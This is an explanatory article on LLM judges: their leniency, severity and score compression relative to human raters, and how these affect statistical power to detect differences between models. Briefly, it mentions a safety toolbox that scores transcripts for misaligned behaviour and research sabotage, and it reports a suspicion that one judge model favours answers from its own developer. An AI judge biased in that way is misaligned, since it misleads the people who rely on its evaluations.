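# Score compression and leniency in LLM judges, and the power to detect differences between models

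## What does an LLM judge measure, and what does it take to see a difference between two models?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Researchers use LLM judges when no answer key exists, as with a travel blog post or a long conversation in which a model may have deceived its user. People can grade these outputs too, but that is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

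Safety testers now also use LLM judges. In October 2025 Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source toolbox in which one model simulates test scenarios for the model being tested and a second model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to evaluate how prone models are to sabotaging AI research.

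In this kind of evaluation, every system answers the same set of items, each of which is a prompt, question or scenario. A system is a model together with its instructions and settings, because the same model may do better or worse under different instructions.

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and scores it on a fixed scale, following written criteria called a rubric. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, writing out its reasoning before giving a whole-number score. Suppose the question is why antibiotics do not cure a cold. The system answers, correctly and clearly, that antibiotics act on bacteria while viruses cause colds, but it does not say what would relieve the symptoms. The judge might note the omission and give an 8.

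In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same item and says which is better, or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 20 make 190), whereas pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer. They add that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss a subtle difference between two, and that its scores are likely to change more than pairwise preferences would if a different model did the judging. Some uses still need an absolute score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how judges grade human solutions to mathematics problems, gives rubric-based grading and feedback to students as examples.

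### Leniency, compression and the ceiling

A pointwise score depends on both the quality of the answer and how the judge uses the scale. The table below uses invented scores to separate the two. Human graders, who serve as the reference, and three judges scored the same ten answers from 1 to 10. The last row gives the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their own mean.

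| Answer | Humans | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A lenient judge scores above the reference, and a severe judge scores below it. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, leniency is a tendency to err towards passing. Judge A is lenient because it scores every answer two points above the human score. It does not compress the scores, because the distances between its scores are the same as the distances between the human scores.

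Judge B has the opposite fault, score compression. Its mean equals the human mean, so it is neither lenient nor severe, but its scores spread little more than a third as widely as the human scores. It gives a 5 to six answers that the humans scored between 4 and 6.

Judge C adds four points to each human score, up to the scale's maximum of 10. The four best answers therefore all receive a 10, although the humans gave them scores from 6 to 8. This is a ceiling effect, in which many outputs share the top score and the differences among them disappear. A floor effect is the same thing at the bottom of the scale. Judge C's leniency has caused some compression, which is one reason people confuse the two.

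Leniency and compression call for different remedies. Subtracting 2 from each of Judge A's scores gives back the human scores, but adding or subtracting a constant can't separate Judge B's fives. Rangel and Davalos (2026) make this point about automated essay grading in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*. One of the models they tested, Kimi-K2.6, behaved like Judge B. It had almost no average bias relative to human graders but still compressed the scale.

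The correlation between a judge's scores and human scores, a common check on judges, does not detect leniency because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores any constant gap between them. Judge A's correlation with the humans is 1, and Judge B's is still about 0.91. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that twelve judges had similar correlations with human essay scores but differed widely in severity.

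### An old problem with human raters

Sunkavalli borrowed the tools for that study from educational measurement. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, a survey of the field, traces the concern about raters to Edgeworth's 1890 paper on "the element of chance" in examinations. The vocabulary came a little later, from the rating of people at work and in the army. According to *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), Kingsbury wrote in 1922 of high and low raters and of a "fear of making distinctions", Kneeland seems to have coined "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. Saal and colleagues also sorted rating errors by the statistic that reveals them. Leniency shows in the mean of the ratings, and restriction of range, the older name for compression, shows in their dispersion. Restriction of range is called "central tendency" when ratings bunch around the middle of the scale,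 but they can also bunch near the top.

The same review warns that most of the studies it covers measured leniency as the distance between the average rating and the midpoint of the scale. That only works if the average person deserves a middling rating, and good employers try to select and train staff who deserve a higher one. Similarly, a mean of 8.6 out of 10 for a leading model doesn't prove that an LLM judge is lenient, because the answers may deserve that score. Measuring leniency requires a reference for what the answers deserve.

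Workplace data show how strong these habits are in people. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, collected ten published distributions of five-point staff appraisals. In each one, at most 2% of employees received the lowest grade. A language model that they asked to rate chief executives avoided the bottom of the scale in much the same way. Showers, in a thesis at Michigan State University, described an early case of crowding at the top of the scale. Students rating their teachers used only the two or three highest options, so small differences in mean rating produced large differences in reported rank. Rankings of AI models can have the same problem.

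### From scores to a difference

Judging whether a small gap between two means deserves attention requires statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a far larger pool of possible questions. The goal is to estimate the mean score a system would get on the whole pool from its mean on the items drawn, but another draw would have given a somewhat different mean. The system's answers also vary when it is asked the same question twice.

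The standard error is the typical size of this variation in the mean. For independent items, it equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, so halving the standard error takes four times as many items. With 50 items and a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error is about 0.2.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed mean. If the mean is 8.6 and the standard error is 0.2, the interval is about 8.2 to 9.0. The 95% describes the method. If one repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true mean. People tend to read more certainty into a single interval than this justifies, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how readers understand statistics.

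The difference between two systems' mean scores also has a standard error. Even equally good systems will almost never get identical means, so analysts usually call a difference significant only when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. With this threshold, equally good systems will still differ significantly about one time in twenty, and such a result is called a false positive.

Because of this caution, some real differences will fall short of the threshold. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. It rises with the number of items and the size of the true difference, and falls with noisier scores or a stricter threshold against false positives. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true difference that an evaluation detects with a stated power, which researchers usually set at 80%. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people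 who run field experiments on poverty, describes it as the size below which one may be unable to distinguish an effect from zero, even if the effect exists.

MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* distinguishes the significance threshold, which applies to the observed difference, from the minimum detectable effect (MDE), which applies to the true difference. Suppose the standard error of a difference is 0.1 points, which puts the threshold at about 0.2. If the true difference is also 0.2, about half of the observed differences will fall below the threshold, so the evaluation will miss the difference about half the time. For an evaluation to detect a difference 80% of the time, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28 points. An observed difference of 0.25 would still be significant, even though it is smaller than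 this MDE. If an evaluation's MDE is larger than any difference one could reasonably have expected, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that two systems are equal.

### Why the same items, and why item by item

Much of the noise in a mean score comes from which items are sampled. Some items are harder than others for every system, so a sample with many hard items lowers every system's mean. If two systems answer the same items, an analyst can remove this noise by subtracting one system's score from the other's on each item and analyzing the differences.

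If one system scores 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 on five items and another scores 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 on the same items, their means are 6.4 and 7.2. Treating the two lists as unrelated samples gives a standard error of about 1.5 for the difference, so the gap of 0.8 looks too small to distinguish from noise. But the item-by-item differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a standard error of 0.2, so the second system's lead is clear. The scores range from 3 to 10, but nearly all of that variation comes from differences between items.

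With real scores, the gain from pairing depends on how much the two systems tend to score low on the same items. By Miller's formula, if the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error), and it needs no new data. This paired analysis works on ordinary pointwise scores. It is different from pairwise comparison, in which the judge looks at two answers side by side.

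Miller also shows how a table of means can mislead, using two fictional models named Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a programming test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. Dreadnought leads on more tests, but the paired analysis favors Galleon, because only Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, can be distinguished from noise. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, and the confidence interval for Galleon's lead, 1.2 to 3.8 points, excludes zero. The intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero. The programming test has only 164 questions. The multilingual test has 2,500, but these are 250 problems in several languages each, and translations of one problem are not independent evidence.

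Suppose a judge scores two models from 1 to 10 on the same 50 items, and their averages are 8.6 and 8.8. If the item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.07 and the interval for the second model's lead runs from 0.06 to 0.34, which excludes zero. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, and the first model may well be the better one. The averages are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them alone which case applies.

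## How lenient and how compressed are judges' scores, and why?

In 2026 several research groups had many models score the same outputs, then compared the scores with human ratings or with one another. The judges differed greatly in severity. Most also compressed the scale, but how much depended on the task, and on some tasks they did not compress it at all.

### Which judges are lenient and which are severe?

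Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had twelve judges from four providers score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which adds five marks out of 200 for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays on four assignments from ASAP, a public collection, and each had scores from two trained human raters. Every judge scored each essay three times, except for one that missed the English essays because its provider had cut off access.

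On the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores ranged, on average, from 30 points above the human raters' scores to 189 points below. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows the average gap for seven of the judges as a percentage of the scale. A negative gap means the judge was more severe than the human raters.

| Judge | Gap, Portuguese essays | Correlation, Portuguese essays | Average gap, English essays |
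|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0% | 0.50 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3% | 0.50 | −11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5% | 0.49 | −16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6% | 0.51 | −21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7% | 0.52 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7% | 0.56 | −17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9% | 0.53 | −18.4% |

Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, and every judge was severe on the English essays. The judges' order from lenient to severe also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B went from most lenient of the twelve in Portuguese to fifth most severe of the remaining eleven in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from most severe to the middle of the group. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order changed only slightly for Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but considerably for English (0.56).

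Trained human raters differ much less in severity than LLM judges do. On each English assignment, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The range across eleven judges will naturally be wider than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'. Gaps this large would change who passes an exam. On one English assignment, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, 66% of all essays passed with the second human rater but failed with the median judge. Only 4% passed with the second human rater but failed with the first.

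The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weaker reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the dataset doesn't say who the raters were or how many scored each essay. If the raters were generous, the judges look more severe than they are. The 219-point span between judges would not change, because different human scores would move every judge's gap by the same amount.

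Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) as judges and found some lenient and others severe. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average difference between a model's scores and the human scores ranged from −0.49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12 of the 18 models scored lower than the humans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model from the same family as V4-Pro, had almost no bias.

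Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, extended the comparison to dialogues and chatbot answers. Their judges included three inexpensive LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted score and write no text. On six of the seven datasets with graded human ratings, all three LLMs and one decision model, Jev, gave lower average scores than the human raters. The pattern stayed the same when the LLMs reasoned for longer and when they were replaced by more expensive models from the same companies.

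The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, scored below the humans on only four of the seven sets, and one of those four results depends on a rounding rule. That set contains essays by learners of English, and for 46.8% of the ratings the average of the human raters fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up, which makes the Decider look 0.46 levels too severe. If they had rounded down, its bias would have been almost exactly zero.

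Researchers can measure differences in leniency between judges without any human reference. In *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), five judges scored the same answers to Meta's GIM benchmark, which has 820 reasoning problems. The answers came from 53 configurations, mostly models at various settings for how long they reason. The researchers estimated how far each judge's scores lay above or below the average of the five, in logits. The logit of a score p between 0 and 1 is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A shift of a given number of logits changes a score more in the middle of the scale than near the ends. For example, adding about 1.10 logits turns 0.5 into 0.75 but 0.95 into only 0.98.

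Among the five judges, leniency ranged from 0.56 logits above average (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.54 below (Claude 4.5 Haiku), a spread of 1.10 logits. The judges' raw average scores differed by at most 8.2 percentage points, as expected if many scores lie near 0 or 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the successor to Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.30 logits more severe than average, so even the direction of the bias can change between versions of one model. These offsets are relative to the five judges' average, so we can't tell from them whether the judges as a group are too generous.

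### Judges that only pass or fail

A pass/fail judge's accuracy doesn't show how lenient it is, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured leniency separately, as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. Suppose two judges each make 20 errors on 600 answers, which makes both 96.7% accurate. The first passes 18 wrong answers and fails 2 right ones, so its leniency is 90% and its reported pass rate is 2.7 percentage points too high. If the second has those counts reversed, its leniency is 10% and its reported pass rate is 2.7 points too low.

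Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects. Each judge received the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and marked Gemini's answer correct or incorrect. The 60 judge designs combined ten models, three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The designs' accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%.

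All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 of the answers. On another 124, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the near-agreement items, at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed. Leniency on these items, meaning the share of a model's errors that passed a wrong answer rather than failed a correct one, ranged from 0% for three OpenAI models to 100% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The designs made few errors on the near-agreement items, so the range from 0% to 100% is less alarming than it sounds. At most six of the 60 designs dissented on any one of these items, so the designs averaged at most about twelve errors each. Over the whole set, a judge with 96.5% accuracy whose errors were all false passes would report a pass rate 3.5 points too high. If another judge had the same accuracy but its errors were all false fails, the two could differ by 7 points on the same system. That gap is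 larger than many of the leads developers report, so comparing two systems' pass rates can mislead if a different judge scored each system.

For most of the answers, the 96.5% accuracy figure measures agreement among judges. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, and they settled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. No design could therefore be wrong on the 429 unanimous answers, and any mistake that nearly all the judges shared counted as a correct verdict.

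The prompt affected leniency too. False passes made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, which added detailed instructions and examples. Nine of the ten models became stricter with more detail. Reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy or leniency. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed lenient throughout, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers from a model by the same developer. All the answers it judged were Gemini's, so they couldn't check whether it was equally lenient with other models' answers.

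Judges of essays were mostly severe, judges with short pass/fail prompts mostly erred towards passing, and individual models departed from both patterns, so LLM judges are not lenient as a general rule. Finding out whether a particular judge is lenient or severe requires measuring it with its actual prompt, on the kind of output it will score.

### How much do judges compress the scale?

Compression was more consistent across models than leniency. In Rangel and Davalos's study of 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, all 18 models, which ranged from 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, compressed the scale. The median model's scores spread 0.62 times as widely as the human scores. Across all models, 97% of scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans rated 6 and 2.15 to essays that humans rated 1.

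The slope of the judge's scores on the human scores also describes compression. It is the average rise in the judge's score for each extra human point. In the invented table in the first section, Judge A has a slope of 1 and Judge B has a slope of one third. Between the worst and best of the real essays, the models' average score rose by 1.85 points while the human score rose by 5, or about 0.37 per human point.

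A low slope can come from weak correlation as well as compression, because the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If a judge's scores spread as widely as the human scores but correlate with them at only 0.5, the slope is 0.5. On average, that judge will score the essays humans rated highest well below the human score, even though its scores aren't compressed. The gap between 6 and 4.00 therefore reflects both compression and disagreement about which essays are best. It is also based on only 10 essays, since human raters seldom gave a 6. The standard deviation ratio of 0.62 is a better measure of compression alone.

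Even that ratio is probably somewhat too low, because human raters' errors widen the spread of their scores beyond the spread in the essays' quality. Earlier researchers found that agreement between human raters on these essays was 0.745, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If about a quarter of the variance in human scores is therefore noise, the models' scores are still clearly compressed, spreading roughly 0.72 times as widely as the essays' quality as humans see it.

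Some of the difference may arise because people reward length more than the models do. Human scores in this dataset correlated at 0.73 with essay length, and the median model's scores at only 0.42. Compared with the human scores, the median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Rangel and Davalos point out that models that give less weight to length may follow the rubric more closely. In that case, the judges would be right to narrow some of the gaps between essays.

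Regression to the mean can also make a judge look compressed. Suppose a rater gives 50 essays the top mark. Some deserve it, and others got it because the rater was in a generous mood. If a second rater or an LLM judge scores the same 50 essays, the average will drop, even if the judge doesn't compress scores at all, because the new scorer is unlikely to be generous to the same essays. For the same reason, the average will rise for essays that the first rater gave the bottom mark.

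On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found that the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human score, so Sunkavalli could not separate compression from luck, and these figures are upper bounds on compression. The English essays allowed a better test because each had two human scores. Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's score and then compared the judges' scores with those of the second rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting.

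Compression still appeared in this test on two of the four English assignments, where all eleven judges became more severe, relative to the second rater, as the essays improved. It did not appear on a third. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the effect reversed, and the judges were relatively more lenient toward the better essays. Disagreement can only lower a slope, so it can't explain the reversal. The judges must have spread their scores on that assignment more widely than the human raters' view of the essays' quality would justify.

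Compression at the top of the scale is easy to see in Rao and Callison-Burch's study of essays by learners of English. The human raters put 36.3% of their ratings at the top two of five levels. The three LLMs and Jev, which the researchers ran in two ways, each put at most 4.2% there, and the Decider put 10.7%. A judge that rarely gives high marks has little room to separate a good essay from an excellent one. Severity and compression are hard to tell apart here, because a judge that marks everything down will also give few ratings at the top of the scale.

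Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a more reassuring result in a second experiment, in which their ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment (how positive or negative they are) and about 500 for toxicity. They compared the models' scores with the average ratings of 10 people per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Across 240 combinations of model, prompt, scale and task, the judges' average score differed from the human average by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and only 7% of the combinations were off by more than 0.3 points. For toxicity, the judges came much closer to the human ratings than two widely used classifiers did.

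These judges may have done so much better than the essay graders because the sentences were short, the question was simple, and averaging many raters removes most of the noise from the reference. But the 0.11 figure measures leniency and severity, not compression, so Judge B in the first section would have a deviation of zero. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment and, for most combinations, above 0.5 points for toxicity.

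Compression is common but not universal in these measurements. Rangel and Davalos found it in every open-weight model they tested, but Sunkavalli's judges compressed scores on two assignments and not on two others. How much the strongest current models compress is less clear. Rangel and Davalos had Claude Fable 5.1 score only 50 of their essays. Its agreement with the human raters (0.748) was about as high as human raters' agreement with each other, but with so few essays the confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

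### Why do scores bunch together?

Researchers have tested two possible causes in experiments on small models: the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and a built-in bias toward certain numbers.

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Earlier studies suggested that this second stage, often called alignment training, makes a model's outputs less varied. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes scores less varied. They compared versions of Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2 from before and after alignment training. Both versions of each model rated translations in seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9, along with grammar corrections and the difficulty of words.

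They measured bunching with kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit in a sharp peak and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the scores' distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If a judge uses all ten scores from 0 to 9 equally often, the kurtosis of its scores is about −1.2. If it gives 98 of 100 translations an 8, one a 7 and one a 9, the kurtosis is 47.

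The models' scores were scattered before alignment training and clustered around 8 afterwards. The clustered scores had much the same distribution whether or not the human scores for a language pair also clustered. For English-to-German translations, kurtosis rose from 0.3 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.4 to 53 for Mistral, compared with 1.5 for the human scores. The effect was weak or absent for translations from Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest that these languages may be rare in the alignment training data, but they had no access to that data.

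Models and language pairs with higher kurtosis also tended to have a lower correlation with human scores, with a correlation of −0.60 between the two quantities. Bunching may not have made the judges less accurate, though. When nearly all the translations are good, a judge should give most of them similar scores, and any judge will have trouble ranking them. This may be true of the English-to-German translations, since their human scores also had the sharpest peak of the seven language pairs.

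The experiment is the most direct evidence on causes because it compares versions of the same model. However, the models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Sato and colleagues also acknowledge that the scattered scores from versions before alignment training may be partly random, because those versions follow instructions poorly. In most cases, alignment training brought the scores closer to human ratings despite the bunching. Mistral's correlation with human scores for Romanian-to-English translations, for example, rose from 0.30 to 0.66.

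Kurtosis is also different from compression. If a judge halves the distance of every score from the mean, its scores are compressed but their kurtosis stays the same. The experiment explains why a small model might give the same score again and again, but not directly why larger models spread their essay scores 0.62 times as widely as people do.

A model's preference for certain numbers could make its scores bunch together even if it judged quality well. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured such preferences by asking five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for random numbers within the range of a scoring scale. A model without preferences would choose every number equally often. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended to choose 1. Changing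 the range changed these preferences, as did putting instructions for a scoring task before the request.

They then used these measurements to correct the judges. If a model chose 1 too often when asked for a random number, they lowered the probability of a 1 when it scored a text, and they raised the probability of numbers it chose too rarely. For judging how similar two sentences are, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from Llama, which went from 0.07 to 0.47, while Qwen and Mistral hardly changed. Number preferences therefore distort some judges' scores, but how much depends on the model.

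The correction failed when judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4, the task closest to ordinary LLM judging. Human raters gave 4 most often, but four of the five judges gave most answers a 3. The same models showed little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made that score even more likely. Something other than a preference for the number must have caused the bunching at 3. Asato and colleagues attribute it to the models' limited ability, but they did not test that explanation.

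A third explanation is that a judge with limited ability gives typical scores when it is uncertain. Suppose a judge's task is to predict human raters' scores with the smallest average squared error. If it can't tell how good an essay is, its best prediction is the average human score, and if it has partial information, its best prediction lies between that average and the score the essay seems to deserve. The standard deviation of these best predictions, divided by that of the human scores, equals the correlation between the two. A judge whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with human scores should therefore spread them half as widely as the humans do, and only a perfect judge should use the full spread.

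The numbers fit this account fairly well. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.53, so a judge of that ability that minimized its squared error would compress its scores to roughly 0.53 of the human spread. The actual figure was 0.62. There is also evidence that safe scores improve agreement with human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on ratings of chatbot answers, a baseline that gave constant scores without reading the answers matched the human rating 60.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best of the three LLMs.

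This account is still a conjecture. None of these studies varied a judge's uncertainty to see whether its scores would bunch more, and a judge may produce the right amount of compression for some other reason. One observation by Sato and colleagues seems to contradict the account. Three of their four models gave the most common score more often to translations whose wording they could easily predict. If unfamiliar text led judges to give a typical score, they should have given it more often to the less predictable translations. The observation isn't conclusive, though, because fluent translations may simply deserve the 8 that these judges gave so often.

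The instructions may also contribute to compression. Rangel and Davalos note that compression was strongest at the rare extreme scores, where the rubric gives a judge the fewest anchors. They also doubt that a single training procedure is responsible, because every model family showed the effect. Alignment training in general could still be responsible, since developers put nearly all chat models through some form of it.

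Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters follow conventions that the rubric leaves out, such as how many small mistakes an essay may contain and still earn the top level. Judges that apply the rubric literally would then be too severe and seldom give the highest scores. Other possible explanations include a tendency to avoid top marks and habits that models share because their training data overlap, and the researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They propose giving the same rubric to untrained human readers. If those readers give high marks just as rarely, the rubric is at fault, and adding example essays for each level might fix it; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be in the models.

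## When does a narrow or lenient scale reduce power, and when is it harmless?

Leniency and compression affect a comparison of two systems only through the gap between the systems' scores and the noise around that gap. A simple linear model of the judge helps to work out when they matter. For each answer,

s = a + b·q + e,

where s is the judge's score, q is the answer's true quality, and e is a random error that averages zero. The constant a raises or lowers every score by the same amount, and the slope b is below 1 if the judge compresses the scale. Judge A in the first section, for example, has a = 2 and b = 1.

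If one judge scores two systems on the same item, the difference between the scores is b(q₂ − q₁) + (e₂ − e₁). The constant a cancels, so a judge that gives every system two extra points is as good for comparing them as one that gives none. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reaches the same result with a model in which items also differ in difficulty. When two systems share items and judges, item difficulty and judge severity both drop out of the difference.

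Meta's GIM benchmark gives some evidence that this works in practice. Its five judges differed in leniency, yet Patel and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.996 between their orderings of the 53 configurations. A high correlation was easier to reach because the configurations ranged from weak to very strong. The order of configurations with similar scores was less stable, and scoring with a single judge could move a configuration by up to three places.

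Leniency does not cancel if different judges score the two systems. On the Portuguese essays that Sunkavalli used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points out of 1,000 more severe than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a team switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two evaluations, a system that hadn't changed would appear to get that much worse. For such cases, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each judge's severity together with the systems' abilities and the items' difficulty. The judges need to score some of the same systems, because otherwise a severe judge looks the same as a judge that happened to score weak systems.

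### Compression and the judge's errors

Suppose the second system is better by 0.30 points on average. Its advantage varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each of the judge's scores contains an error with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the judge does not compress the scale, the per-item score differences between the systems have a variance of 1.5² + 2 × 0.6² = 2.97 (a standard deviation of 1.72). Detecting the difference with 80% power then takes about 260 items (the next section gives the general formula). Even with an error-free judge, it would take 196, because the second system's real advantage varies between items.

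If the judge compresses the scale with b = 0.4, the average difference in score falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and the item-to-item variation in the real advantage falls by the same factor, from 1.5 to 0.6. The number of items needed then depends on how the judge's errors change.

| Judge | Error per score | Average difference | Standard deviation of differences | Items needed | Items needed with whole-number scores |
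|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale (b = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.72 | 259 | 274 |
| Compressed (b = 0.4), errors unchanged | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.04 | 589 | 680 |
| Compressed (b = 0.4), errors shrink too | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 259 | 350 |

If the errors shrink by the same factor as everything else, compression only changes the units, like measuring in metres instead of feet, and does not reduce power. If the errors stay at 0.6, they become 2.5 times as large relative to the differences in quality, and the evaluation needs more than twice as many items. Multiplying the compressed scores by 2.5 would restore the average difference of 0.30 but not the power, because it would enlarge the errors too.

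Both cases are plausible. A judge that forms a noisy impression of an answer and then turns it into a cautious score will shrink its errors along with the differences. If the noise instead comes from the last step, when the model picks one number out of several likely ones, it may not shrink. Scoring the same answers several times is a partial check, because it measures random errors relative to the spread between answers but misses errors that the judge repeats every time.

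The analyst doesn't need to know b to run the significance test, because the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences already reflects both the compression and the noise. But b is needed to interpret the size of the difference. Without it, a reader who sees a lead of 0.12 on a ten-point scale may dismiss it as trivial when the real lead is 0.30.

### Rounding and ties

Most judges give whole-number scores. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, as long as the scores spread over more than a step or so. On the full scale, this raises the number of items needed only from 259 to 274. On the compressed scale with smaller errors, the number rises from 259 to 350, because the rounding step is still one point while the differences have shrunk. Compression that would be harmless with decimal scores therefore requires about a third more items with whole-number scores.

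Rounding also produces ties. Suppose two systems answer 100 items and the judge gives both the same score on 80 of them. The sign test drops those ties and compares how many of the other 20 items each system won. If the systems are equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14–6 occurs about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15–5 about 4%. The better system therefore has to win at least 15 of the 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of doing that, it must win about 80% of untied items in the long run. With 100 untied items, 61 wins would be enough, and a long-run win rate of about 65% would give the same power.

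Forcing a judge to break ties can reduce power. Suppose two systems tie on 80 of 100 items and the better one wins the rest 16–4, which is a significant difference. If the judge then breaks the ties at random and they split evenly, the result becomes 56–44, which is not significant. A finer scale adds power only if the judge can detect real differences between answers it previously scored the same.

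### Scores at the end of the scale

The linear model assumes that the scale has no ends. To see the effect of a ceiling, suppose the quality of two systems' answers is normally distributed, with means of 9.0 and 9.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for each system. The judge scores each answer at its true quality, except that answers above 10 get a 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, the systems answer separate sets of items.

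Without the cap, the evaluation needs about 392 items per system for 80% power. With the cap, 25% of the first system's answers and 32% of the second's receive a 10, and the difference between the means shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. The scores also vary less, but not by enough to offset the smaller difference, so the evaluation needs about 14% more items, or 448 per system.

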